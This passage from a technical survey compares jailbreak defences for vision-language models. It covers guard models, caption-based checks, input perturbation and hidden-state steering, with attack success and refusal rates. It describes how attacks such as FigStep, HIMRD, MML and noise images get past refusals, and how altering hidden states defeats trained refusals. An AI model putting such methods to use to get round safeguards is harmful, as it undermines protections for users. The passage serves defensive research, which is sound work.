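Jia and colleagues compared a trained defence, VLGuard fine-tuning, with a training-free one, CoCA, on LLaVA-1.5. HIMRD, an attack that splits the harmful intent between image and text, succeeded 20.2% of the time without a defence, 1.2% after VLGuard fine-tuning and 0.33% with CoCA. Both defences also nearly eliminated FigStep attacks, which had succeeded 15.5% of the time, so training showed no advantage over CoCA in these results.

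Some figures in that paper disagree. The text gives HIMRD's undefended rate as 20.4%, not 20.2%. It also reports that VLGuard raised MML's success rate from 0.93% to 1.73%, while the table gives 0.67% and 1.13%. The differences are too small to affect the main comparison. But MML hardly ever worked on this model, so neither pair of figures is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning can create new weaknesses.

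CoCA did much worse in the MMAligner experiments. On harmful MM-SafetyBench prompts, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate from 25.4% to 22.4%, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's from 61.3% to 22.0%. Scoring may explain part of the conflict. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed, so a vague answer counts as a successful defence even if the model never refuses. Scoring can't explain all of it, because a guard model rated only 66.5% of LLaVA's answers harmless with CoCA, up from 61.4%. The attacks also differed, and CoCA is sensitive to the wording of its instruction.

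The MMAligner experiments also compared several kinds of training on the same 200 pairs of examples from MM-SafetyBench. These are the average refusal rates of four models on 772 other harmful prompts from that test set:

| Defence | Weights trained | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.1% |
| AdaShield, with a pool of prompts | None | 73.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA matrices | 67.3% |
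| Connector tuning | Connector only | 70.8% |
| MMAligner | LoRA matrices | 99.8% |

With so few examples, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a well-chosen prompt. It also transferred poorly. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 10.6% of VLGuard's test prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 8.4% without any defence and 100% with MMAligner.

Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning needs nearly ten times as many safety examples to match MMAligner's refusal rate. The larger set was probably VLGuard's 2,000 training prompts, but they give no refusal rates for that run in their main results, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

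Refusal rates alone can also make training look easier than it is. Another fine-tuning recipe, by Wang and colleagues, reached a 100% refusal rate with the same 200 pairs, but the resulting models often refused harmless requests too. A model can learn to refuse from very few examples, but teaching it which requests to refuse is harder. MMAligner did this while lowering the MMBench score by about 1.1%.

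Changing the weights has another advantage for open models, because trained refusals are part of the downloaded file, whereas users can delete a safety prompt or switch off an external filter. Someone who can alter the hidden states may still get past the trained refusals. When Zhang and colleagues pushed MMAligner's hidden states back across the boundary, they got coherent harmful answers to 0% to 30% of requests, depending on the model. Optimised noise in the image succeeded at most 5% of the time.

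### Replacing the base model

Operators often replace the model they are protecting, and each degree of training then demands something different:

| Degree | Work for a new base model |
|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | Test the same wording again |
| Calibration | Rerun the examples and recompute the vector, boundary or threshold |
| Borrowed part | Keep the part and check its thresholds |
| New part on a frozen model | Train the part again, unless it transfers |
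| Changed weights | Fine-tune the new model and repeat the safety and utility tests |

Even a fixed safety instruction needs to be retested on each new model. AdaShield's prompts brought the refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench to 92.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 39.4% for its successor, LLaVA-NeXT.

Borrowed trained components are the easiest to carry over to a new model. Ding and colleagues used the same two thresholds for all seven models they tested. GuardAlign also keeps one threshold for its patches, but it requires a new choice of middle layers for each model because models differ in depth.

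New parts vary more in how easily they move to another model. SafetyReminder's soft prompt consists of vectors the size of one model's hidden states, so it may not fit another model, and its detector needs retraining too. DAVSP's border consists of pixels, which any model can accept. Zhang and colleagues trained one on LLaVA-1.5-13B and moved it to Qwen2-VL-7B, which then resisted 98% of FigStep attacks. The border can therefore work on another model, but the 98% figure overstates how much protection carried over, because FigStep succeeded against an undefended Qwen2-VL-7B only 26.6% of the time in Tang and colleagues' tests.

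When a defence changes a model's weights, only its training data and recipe can be reused on another model. The data and recipe behind SafeLLaVA also produced safer versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but each model needed separate training and adjustments to settings such as the learning rate. MMAligner needs a new direction, boundary and choice of layer for each model before training can start. The same 200 pairs of examples were used for all four test models, but the layers chosen were 23, 29, 24 and 30.

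## What counts as image-aware

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of two bottles and asks, "Can I mix these in a bucket?" The question is harmless if the bottles contain vinegar and water, but mixing bleach and ammonia gives off poisonous gas. A defence that checks only the question's text cannot tell these cases apart.

Even so, many defences never receive the picture, and some of them work well. The difference that the picture makes is easiest to see in defences that work from outside the model, by changing or checking what goes in and what comes out. (Others use the picture inside the decoder, for example by giving its visual tokens less weight.)

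### Defences that ignore the picture

The fixed safety instruction AdaShield-S is the simplest of these. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, designed it for attacks such as FigStep, where the text is harmless and the picture carries the harmful request. It tells the model to do four things:

1. examine the image for text or objects that suggest harmful activity
2. consider the image and the request together
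3. reply "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous
4. otherwise carry out the request

Wang and colleagues included the exact reply because the models they tested refused reliably only when the instruction specified how to refuse. The last step is meant to limit false refusals, but later tests still found many.

AdaShield-S puts the same instruction before every request. It can still stop image attacks because the protected model processes the picture, and the instruction changes how the model responds to it. In *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, AdaShield-S cut the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 22.2% to 3.5% across six open models. But the instruction adds no information about the picture, so if the model can't read a blurred label, telling it to look carefully probably won't help.

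Some of the evidence for AdaShield is weaker than it looks, because AdaShield's instruction tells the model to use a phrase that many researchers count as a refusal. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) told three models to answer every question and then say "I'm sorry". FigStep's success rate, measured by keywords, fell almost to zero, although the instruction did nothing to make the answers safer.

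Guo and colleagues also built a defence called LLM-Pipeline, which checks the question before the protected model answers. It has two steps:

1. A separate language model, Llama 3.1, reads the text of the request without the picture. If it judges the request harmful, the system rejects it.
2. If the request passes, the vision-language model receives the text and the picture and answers as usual.

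This approach relies on the refusals of a text-only language model, which images cannot affect. It works well when the harm is in the text. VLSafe pairs harmful questions with harmless photographs, and its attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time against LLaVA-1.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 0.7% of them.

The detector works badly when the harmful content is in the image. It missed 77.7% of the MM-SafetyBench requests that show the key phrase as text in the image. A typical question in that set asks for the steps of the activity named at the bottom of the image, and its wording would be the same whether the activity was baking or making drugs.

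The detector missed only 26.2% of FigStep requests, which seems to contradict this, because FigStep normally sends the same neutral sentence with every picture. But Guo and colleagues class both FigStep's text and its images as unsafe, so they probably gave the detector a written version of each harmful request. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well a text check would work against the usual form of the attack.

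A defence can instead check the answer. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) built MLLM-Protector to do this. They compare images to a "foreign language" that safety training never covered, and note that image signals vary continuously, which makes them harder to train on than a fixed vocabulary. The answer, however, is ordinary text, so MLLM-Protector's two language models can check it and, if necessary, rewrite it. ShieldLM and Llama Guard 3 also check the answer, but they only label it safe or unsafe.

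Checking the model's answer can stop attacks that checking the text prompt would miss. FigStep's text prompt asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list, and the image supplies the title. The prompt is the same whether the title is about cakes or illegal drugs, so the harmful topic appears in the finished list but not in the prompt.

Text-only answer checks fail when the answer, like the question, makes sense only with the picture. If the model replies "Yes, use equal parts" to the question about the two bottles, the reply contains nothing a text classifier could flag as harmful. The same is true of "the one on the left" or a plain "yes". More training on text cannot fix this, because the classifier never receives the information that makes the answer dangerous.

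### Turning the picture into a caption

ECSO (*Eyes Closed, Safety On*; Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the picture in words so that a text-based safety mechanism can use the information. The method relies on the fact that removing the picture restores many models' refusals. Gou and colleagues also found that models are good at recognising harm in their own answers. They collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe, and asked five models to classify them. LLaVA-1.5-7B and one other model were right more than 95% of the time, with or without the picture.

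ECSO uses the protected model for all four of its steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It receives its own answer and says whether that answer is harmful. If it says no, the user gets the answer.
3. If it says yes, the model writes a caption of the picture, with the user's question in view.
4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the picture. The prompt asks for a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" reply.

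For the bottles, the caption might be "a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia". The danger is now in the text, where the model's original safety training applies.

The caption has to be written with the question in mind, or it may leave out what the user needs. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the question depended on where two elephants were standing. A general caption omitted their positions and led to a wrong answer, while a caption written for that question included them and led to the right one.

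ECSO raised the share of harmless answers substantially. On eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios with the key phrase drawn in the image, the share for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 48.1% to 90.3%. (The paper prints an undefended average of 31.7%, but its eight scenario figures average 48.1%, which also fits the gain of 42.2 points that it reports.)

Removing the picture may not fully account for this. When Gou and colleagues gave the model the same harmful requests as text only, 81.9% of the answers were harmless, so ECSO did better than having no picture at all. They attribute the difference to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL", which means part of the benefit comes from an ordinary safety instruction.

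On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. When Gou and colleagues kept the picture alongside the caption in the last step, the share was still 85.6%. Removing the picture therefore added only about six points on this set, even though they call it the key to safer answers. Doing so mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

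False alarms do less harm in ECSO than in a filter that refuses to answer, because the user still gets an answer based on the caption. Across five models and three sets of ordinary image questions, the self-check wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of the questions. Missed alarms are a more serious weakness, because the caption step never runs if the model judges its own harmful answer safe.

LLM-Pipeline can use captions too. Guo and colleagues used a separate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to caption each picture and gave the caption to the text detector. On the MM-SafetyBench images with drawn text, this reduced the share of requests that the smaller Llama 3.1 missed from 77.7% to 38.3%. The miss rate of the 70-billion-parameter version hardly changed, falling from 87.6% to 86.7%. Captions can evidently help a text detector recognise harm, but the benefit is small for some detectors.

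### Altering the picture

A caption preserves what the picture means. Two other defences change the picture and measure how much else changes with it.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the idea that attacks are fragile. An attacker often has to search for an input that works, so a small change can make it fail, whereas small changes rarely affect the answer to an ordinary question. JailGuard makes several altered copies of the input, eight by default, runs the protected model on each, and flags the input if the answers differ by more than a threshold.

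All eight answers should describe a dog if the image is a photograph of one. If the image contains optimised noise, some of the alterations will probably spoil the noise, so the model refuses some copies and gives harmful answers to others, and this disagreement reveals the attack.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 18 ways to alter text and images, and JailGuard's default version combines three of them. They tested it on 11,000 inputs that included 15 types of attack, some of which hijack a system's task rather than ask for harmful content. JailGuard classified 82.90% of the image inputs correctly, at least 12 points better than the other detectors they tried. Using four copies instead of eight made little difference. They advise users to choose the alterations again for their own systems, so moving JailGuard to a new model takes some work.

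JailGuard also needs a protected model that refuses at least some of the time, so it works less well on the models that most need a defence. If a model gives a harmful answer to all eight copies, the answers agree and JailGuard misses the attack. Xu, Qi and colleagues measured this effect in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), using images with optimised noise. JailGuard detected 94.0% of the attacks on GPT-4V, but only 39.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 32.3% on InstructBLIP.

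Xu and colleagues' own defence, CIDER, avoids this problem by not consulting the protected model. It specifically targets optimised noise, which they assume works by carrying some of the meaning of a harmful request. If so, the noise should bring the image's vector closer to the request's vector, and removing the noise should move the two apart.

CIDER uses the encoders from LLaVA-1.5-7B to turn the text and the image into vectors and measures their cosine similarity, a number that is higher when two vectors point in similar directions. A diffusion model then removes noise from the image in 350 small steps, and CIDER measures the similarity again after every 50. At each of these points it computes:

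drop = similarity of text and original image − similarity of text and denoised image

The system refuses if the similarity between the image and the request ever drops by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it would refuse when an attack image's similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.21, but would let through a clean photograph whose similarity falls from 0.20 to 0.19.

CIDER measures how much denoising an image changes its similarity to the request, because the similarity alone doesn't reliably distinguish attack images from clean ones. Xu and colleagues found that similarity varied so much between requests that the scores for clean and attack images overlapped. Denoising the image and letting the model answer wasn't enough either, since many attacks still worked.

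In its main test, CIDER detected 79.69% of 800 attacks. The attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 60% to 0%, which implies that the attacks it missed would have failed anyway. CIDER also generalised to a second method of generating noise, detecting 93.87% of the attacks.

CIDER lowered scores on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, by about 30%, even though Xu and colleagues chose its threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass. They attribute the lower scores to CIDER refusing outright whenever it flags an image. The way they set the threshold may matter more. They used harmful requests paired with five unrelated clean photographs, whereas an ordinary question is usually about the picture. The similarity between such a question and its picture depends on details that denoising may remove, so even a clean picture could show a large drop in similarity and be flagged.

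### Classifying the picture

A more direct approach is to decide whether the image itself shows something harmful. SafeCLIP does this with the CLS token, a vector the CLIP encoder produces to summarise the whole image. CLIP was trained to match this vector with captions. LLaVA already computes it alongside a vector for each patch, but passes only the patch vectors to its decoder.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, compare the summary vector with written descriptions in eight categories: pornography, blood, guns, knives, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes and neutral scenes. Each category has five descriptions, which CLIP's text encoder turns into vectors in advance. SafeCLIP measures the cosine similarity between the picture and each description and converts the similarities into probabilities:

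probability of a category = e^(100 × its similarity) ÷ the sum of e^(100 × similarity) over all eight categories

SafeCLIP does this for each of the five sets of descriptions and averages the results. If any harmful category scores above 0.6, it flags the picture.

The factor of 100, which comes from CLIP's training, turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to the knife description, 0.25 to the neutral one and 0.20 to each of the other six. The probability for knives is then about 88%, and SafeCLIP flags the picture.

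When SafeCLIP flags an input, it adds an instruction for the model to check the image for harmful content, refuse if it finds any and otherwise answer. The model can therefore still answer after a false alarm, but it can also fail to refuse an input that was correctly flagged.

Zhao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe more than 16,000 harmful images. Without a defence, the model refused no more than 3.2% of the images in any category. The average refusal rate rose to about 67% with SafeCLIP, compared with 53% with ECSO and 49% with LlavaGuard. SafeCLIP raised false alarms on 3.2% of neutral images, compared with 10.7% for ECSO. Gou and colleagues reported false-alarm rates of no more than 1.2% for ECSO on the same model, but they used different images and questions.

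These results measure something narrower than protection from jailbreaks. A refusal to describe a picture of a beer counts as a success here, though many operators would call it a false refusal. None of the eight categories covers requests for malware or fraud, or the harmful text in FigStep's images. SafeCLIP can also miss a small object in a busy scene because it relies on a summary of the whole image, a weakness Zhu and colleagues found in ETA's CLIP score.

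Image guard models do the same job with a larger trained network. LlavaGuard is a vision-language model trained to judge whether images comply with a safety policy. It can recognise more complicated scenes than a similarity score, but its performance depends on its training. In Zhao and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 with LlavaGuard refused 84.0% of the pornographic images, 31.0% of those with knives and 8.2% of those with alcohol.

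A guard that classifies only the image can't distinguish a harmless question from a harmful one about the same picture. Someone might upload a photograph of a kitchen knife and ask how to sharpen it, or how to get it through airport security. LlavaGuard has to give both requests the same label because the image is the same. Meta's Llama Guard 4 can classify the text and image together, so in principle it should be able to separate them. It could also separate the two questions about the bottles if it correctly identifies the liquids and the effect of mixing them.

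### Borderline cases

AdaShield-S fails the test of swapping the image while keeping the text fixed. It adds the same sentence, an instruction to examine the image, whether the image shows a kitten or a bomb. The "ignore the image" instruction in Yin and colleagues' audit also mentions the image but does not depend on its content.

SafeCLIP adds an instruction much like AdaShield-S's, but only after flagging the image, which makes SafeCLIP image-aware.

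AdaShield-A, the adaptive version with a pool of rewritten instructions, belongs in the other category. Wang and colleagues build the pool from a few harmful requests and their images. They keep the instructions that also work on other examples and store each one with the request that produced it.

At run time, AdaShield-A picks the instruction whose stored request is most similar to the new one. In the version described in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the choice depends on both the picture and the question, so changing the picture can change the instruction. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) adds that AdaShield-A can omit the instruction if the input is not similar enough to any stored attack. AdaShield-A is therefore image-aware both in its preparation and in use.

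This seems to help a little. In the *MMJ-Bench* comparison, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time with the adaptive version, AdaShield-A, and 3.5% with AdaShield-S. AdaShield-A did better on five of the six models. But its instructions are also more detailed and varied, so the image may explain only part of the improvement.

A classifier that reads only the text of the model's answer is not image-aware, even if the answer describes the picture. Suppose the model writes, "The photograph shows bleach and ammonia. Yes, use equal parts." The classifier could recognise the danger, but changing the picture while keeping that answer fixed would not change its verdict. If the model left out the first sentence, the text would contain no evidence of the danger.

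ECSO and the captioned version of LLM-Pipeline also check text, but they obtain the image description themselves. Changing the image changes the caption, which may change ECSO's second answer or LLM-Pipeline's verdict, so both defences are image-aware. Guo and colleagues call their detector, LLM-Pipeline, "vision-free". That is true of the language model that makes the decision, but "image-aware" describes the whole system, including the captioner.

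### Thirteen defences on GPT-4o

Jia and colleagues ran 13 of these outside defences on the same model, GPT-4o, which lets us check whether using the image helps. Besides those already described, they tested UniGuard, which purifies the input to disrupt attacks, and DPS, which gives the model partial views of the image. GuardReasoner-VL and QGuard are guard models that check the request before the protected model answers.

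The four attacks were FigStep, MML (which disguises requests), HIMRD (which splits them) and CS-DJ (which uses visual content to distract the model from the harm). The figures below are attack success rates in per cent. The second column shows the outcome of the swap test and is not part of Jia and colleagues' results.

| Defence | Uses the image | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
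| None | – | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 |
| AdaShield-S | No | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 | 1.40 |
| MLLM-Protector | No | 14.87 | 4.60 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 18.40 | 8.53 | 19.93 | 7.60 |
| ShieldLM | No | 21.07 | 9.07 | 56.27 | 7.20 |
| ECSO | Yes | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 | 5.67 |
| JailGuard | Yes | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 | 10.07 |
| CIDER | Yes | 3.20 | 9.20 | 55.47 | 10.13 |
| UniGuard | Yes | 3.53 | 6.33 | 49.53 | 3.87 |
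| DPS | Yes | 10.47 | 3.13 | 42.13 | 5.00 |
| LlavaGuard | Yes | 21.40 | 9.20 | 56.27 | 12.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | 21.60 | 9.40 | 55.67 | 1.27 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Yes | 19.07 | 8.47 | 55.60 | 3.00 |
| QGuard | Yes | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

A guard can receive the image and still fail to stop an attack, as the MML results show most clearly. Llama Guard 4 had access to the image but left MML's success rate almost unchanged, at 55.67%, while MLLM-Protector checked only the answer and stopped nearly every attack. This is probably because MML hides the request in a form that a guard may not decode, whereas GPT-4o decodes it and then writes the harmful content in plain words.

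That can't be the whole explanation, because ShieldLM also reads the answer and stopped almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 was in between, at 19.93%. All three answer checkers had the same kind of information, so the large differences must come from how their developers trained them and what each checker treats as harmful.

Jia and colleagues conclude that input-side protection gets worse against MML. This is true of most of the input defences they tested, but QGuard, which checks the request, had the lowest rate of all, 0.13%. An input guard can evidently block MML, although the results don't show whether QGuard decoded the request or flagged it only for its unusual form.

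The results against CS-DJ are the strongest evidence for using the image. The three most effective defences, JailGuard, CIDER and UniGuard, all alter the image or measure the effect of altering it. CIDER cut the attack's success rate from 23.00% to 3.20%, even though it was designed for optimised noise. This suggests that CS-DJ depends on a visual arrangement that small changes can disrupt. The same three defences did little against MML, and JailGuard and CIDER also did little against FigStep, probably because its large printed letters remain readable after blurring or denoising.

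HIMRD's text and image each look harmless alone, so one would expect a guard to need both to detect the attack. LlavaGuard, which judges the image, only reduced the success rate from 12.87% to 12.13%, while Llama Guard 4, which reads both, reduced it to 1.27%. But AdaShield-S, which adds an instruction and reads neither, reduced it to 1.40%. GPT-4o can combine the text and image itself, and the instruction apparently made it act on their combined meaning.

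Weighting the four attacks equally, the average attack success rate falls from 25.5% without a defence to 5.6% with QGuard and 5.9% with MLLM-Protector. Of these two, the best defences overall, only QGuard uses the image. LlavaGuard also uses it but had the worst average of the defences, 24.8%. On this evidence, we can infer from a defence being image-aware which attacks it could detect, but very little about how many it will detect.

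The ranking would be more useful if the table also reported false refusals, because a filter that blocked every request would score zero against all four attacks and rank first. The most successful defences may also have blocked many harmless requests, and CIDER's loss of about 30% on MM-Vet is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

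## Defences that work inside the model

All thirteen of those defences work from outside GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. With an open model, an operator can also change the hidden states while the model processes a request. If an image weakens refusals by shifting the hidden states, shifting them back should restore the refusals.

### Subtracting a direction

Many of these defences subtract a vector from the hidden state at a chosen decoder layer, and the model continues from the altered state.

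The audit by Yin and colleagues contains the simplest version. It starts by measuring how far a harmless image moves the hidden state for a prompt *x*:

shift(*x*) = *h*_B(*x*) − *h*_T(*x*)

Here *h*_T(*x*) is the hidden state for the text alone, and *h*_B(*x*) is the state for the same text with a benign image. The next step is to average this over *n* calibration prompts:

mean shift = (1/*n*) × sum of shift(*x*) over the *n* prompts

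Dividing the mean shift by its own length leaves a vector *u* of length 1, which gives only the direction. When a request arrives, the defence replaces its hidden state *h*(*x*):

new *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) − α × ‖shift(*x*)‖ × *u*

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the defence subtracts as much as a benign image would have added to this prompt. The strength setting α is normally 1.

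Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the text-only state is (2, 1) and a jailbreak image moves it to (5, 5), a distance of 5. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a benign image would have moved this prompt's state by 4. The defence subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which gives (2.6, 1.8), a distance of 1.0 from the text-only state.

Yin and colleagues also subtracted random vectors of the same length, to check whether any large change would disrupt the image's effect. In the example, the random direction (0.8, −0.6) gives (1.8, 7.4), which is 6.4 from the text-only state, further than before. This direction is perpendicular to *u*, which is realistic because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given direction.

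As the example suggests, subtracting the mean shift at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the refusal rate on 63 jailbreak prompts from 15.9% to 61.9%, while random vectors left it at 15.9%.

The refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of layer. Yin and colleagues tried three layers in each of five models, and the rate rose by 6 to 29 percentage points at the earliest layer and by 54 to 79 at the latest. The rate also depends on the strength, α. In a separate run on 40 prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 32.5% of them with α at 1 and 72.5% with α at 2. The rate rose from 32.5% to 57.5% within the range from 1 to 1.5, which the audit describes as a plateau.

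The direction seems to reflect the presence of an image more than its content. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean shifts for benign and jailbreak images had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the similarity was at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations of model and layer. An operator can therefore calibrate the defence with 50 to 97 prompts and benign images, without collecting attack images.

Yin and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their conclusion that jailbreak images are distinguished by how far they push the state along this shared direction. They measured how well different scores separate jailbreak images from benign ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The position along the shared direction had an average AUC of 0.66. Classifiers that used the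 whole hidden state averaged 0.99, and they did about as well after the researchers removed the shared direction. Most of the information that separates the two kinds of image must therefore be elsewhere in the hidden state.

### CMRM: undoing the effect of having an image

CMRM stands for Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation. Liu and colleagues designed it to return the hidden state to the region where the language model learned to refuse. They assume that the state for a request with an image has two parts:

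state with image = ideal state + α × (state with meaningless image − text-only state)

The ideal state would contain what the picture shows, without the side effect of having a picture at all. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

ideal state = state with image + α × (text-only state − state with meaningless image)

The meaningless image has no content, so the correction should not affect the content of the user's picture. CMRM also does not need a record of which prompts the model refused.

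There are two versions. The per-request version calculates a new correction for each request. The stored version collects the differences for a set of example prompts and keeps their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. This direction may differ from the average difference, which the audit uses.

Two formulas in the CMRM paper have opposite signs. One adds the text-minus-image vector, as above, and a later one subtracts it. Reimplementations should add it, because only adding it moves the state towards the text-only region.

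Liu and colleagues applied the correction to the last token at every layer. These are the percentages of unsafe answers on VLSafe:

| Model | No defence | CMRM, stored | CMRM, per request | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

Accuracy fell only slightly. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 68.0% to 65.9% with the stored version and to 66.1% with the per-request version. The larger LLaVA's score hardly changed.

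On 330 jailbreak prompts from the internet, the unsafe rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 21.5% to 8.3% with the stored version and 4.6% with the per-request one. Both are below the 12.7% for text alone, so CMRM must have done more than restore the model's text-only behaviour. One example suggests that it may also have confused the model. When the prompt asked how to hurt people with skis, the per-request version answered, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean," which is safe but doesn't read much like a refusal. With the strength, α, set to 2, the stored version produced only "I am not sure about something", so an operator can't simply keep raising α.

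The calibration prompts also came partly from the same datasets as the test prompts. Liu and colleagues set aside 20% of each safety set for calibration and added examples from LLaVA-Bench, one of their two tests of ordinary ability. In a better check, they calibrated on VLSafe alone and tested on the internet jailbreaks. The unsafe rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 6.1%, so the stored vector does work on a different kind of prompt.

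A more serious gap is that these tests always put the harm in the words. In a FigStep attack, only the picture names the harmful topic, so the text-only state is that of a harmless request, and moving towards it gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. The audit doesn't cover such attacks either, because it kept only prompts that the models refused as text.

### ShiftDC: removing only part of the shift

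ShiftDC avoids this problem by comparing the picture with a caption, which can name the harmful topic. Zou and colleagues first compute a safety direction *s* from text:

*s* = average state for safe requests − average state for unsafe requests

The 160 unsafe requests came from MM-SafetyBench, and the 160 safe ones came from the conversations used to train LLaVA. Each request had three kinds of image (a picture, drawn text, and both together), which the model turned into captions. Zou and colleagues left out five scenarios, including legal and financial advice, because the models rarely refuse those requests even as text. ShiftDC can restore a refusal only if the language model would already refuse the request as text.

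At run time, the defence has four steps:

1. The model writes a caption of the picture, with the user's request in view.
2. The software records the last token's hidden state for the request with the caption, and again for the request with the picture. The difference between them, picture minus caption, is the vector *m*.
3. It calculates the part of *m* that lies along the safety direction.
4. It subtracts that part from the hidden state for the picture, and the model continues.

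The formula for the part along *s* is:

part to remove = (*m* · *s* ÷ ‖*s*‖²) × *s*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. In the earlier example, the caption's state is (2, 1) and the picture's is (5, 5), so *m* is (3, 4). If *s* is (1, 0), the part to remove is (3, 0), and the corrected state is (2, 5). The first number, which here represents safety, returns to its caption value. The second keeps its whole change, which might represent the colour of a car or the position of a cup.

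ShiftDC's formula removes this part whichever way it points, so it also removes a useful warning when a picture makes a request look more dangerous than its caption does.

To test the premise, Zou and colleagues divided harmful requests into those that got past the model's refusals and those that did not. The average shift from caption to picture had a cosine similarity with the safety direction above 0.7 for the successful attacks and below 0.2 for the failed ones. This is a correlation, but one we would expect if the shift along *s* weakens refusals.

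ShiftDC was tested on five models, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. On FigStep, it cut the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 8.5%. On the MM-SafetyBench images with drawn text, the average rate fell only from 69.3% to 39.7%, but results varied widely by category. The rate for illegal activity fell from 70.3% to 6.4%, while the rate for financial advice fell from 100% to 98%. The model's MM-Vet score was almost unchanged, at 30.4 with ShiftDC and 30.5 without it.

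Two evaluation choices probably make ShiftDC look better than it is. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a long list that includes "However", "harmful" and "responsible", so a harmful answer that ended with a warning could count as a success for the defence. They also made the comparison with ECSO on ordinary questions unfair by dropping ECSO's self-check and replacing every picture with a caption. This version of ECSO scored 25.4 on MM-Vet, and the original would probably have lost much less.

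CMRM and ShiftDC also work best on different layers. For CMRM on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the unsafe rate on VLSafe was 4.3% when Liu and colleagues changed all 32 layers and 16.9% when they changed only layers 5 to 24. ShiftDC did worst when Zou and colleagues changed every layer and best when they started in the middle. The example run in their released code changes layers 10 to 31. They suggest that the early layers don't yet have a clear safety direction. CMRM may avoid this problem because it only has to capture the effect of adding an image, which could already be present in the early layers.

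### How the audit's versions differ

The audit's "CMRM-like" defence is a different method from CMRM because it uses no images. The candidate closest to the original is the image-conditioning shift, which also compares the same prompt with and without an image. That candidate's results are the audit's best indication of how CMRM might perform on other model families, but they may understate its performance because the audit changed one layer at a time, while CMRM worked best when applied to all layers.

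The audit's "ShiftDC-like" version is closer to its original, but it has no caption step and always subtracts along the same stored direction. The size of the subtraction depends on how far a benign image would move the prompt, whereas in ShiftDC it depends on the user's own image. If a holiday photograph causes almost no shift along the safety direction, ShiftDC changes almost nothing, but the audit's version still subtracts the full amount.

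The audit does support part of ShiftDC's premise. Yin and colleagues found that the image-conditioning shift had a positive cosine similarity with the text-only refusal direction in all 15 combinations of model and layer, with an average of 0.35. On average, then, about a third of the shift's length lies along that direction. A method like ShiftDC would remove that part and keep the rest.

The audit's accuracy figures for the CMRM-like defence are less trustworthy. On ordinary image questions, they match those for the image-conditioning shift to three decimal places in all 30 comparisons. This is unlikely to be chance, because the two directions are clearly different and produced different refusal rates. Yin and colleagues don't explain the match, and the same vector may have produced both sets of figures by mistake.

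### Choosing when and what to steer

A defence that alters every request risks making the model handle ordinary ones worse. Yin and colleagues therefore tried a version that subtracts the vector only when the shift is longer than the median in the calibration data. Across the LLaVA and Pixtral models, average refusal recovery was 21.6 points with this condition and 21.9 without it. An operator could use the condition to leave more harmless requests unaltered, with almost no loss in refusals.

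Other methods are more selective about what they remove. Wei and colleagues argue that the model recognises harm in jailbreak inputs but fails to refuse. Their method, JRS-Rem, removes the part of the image's shift that lies along a "jailbreak direction", which separates jailbroken inputs from refused ones. ShiftDC uses a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones, so the two methods reflect the earlier disagreement about what causes jailbreaks.

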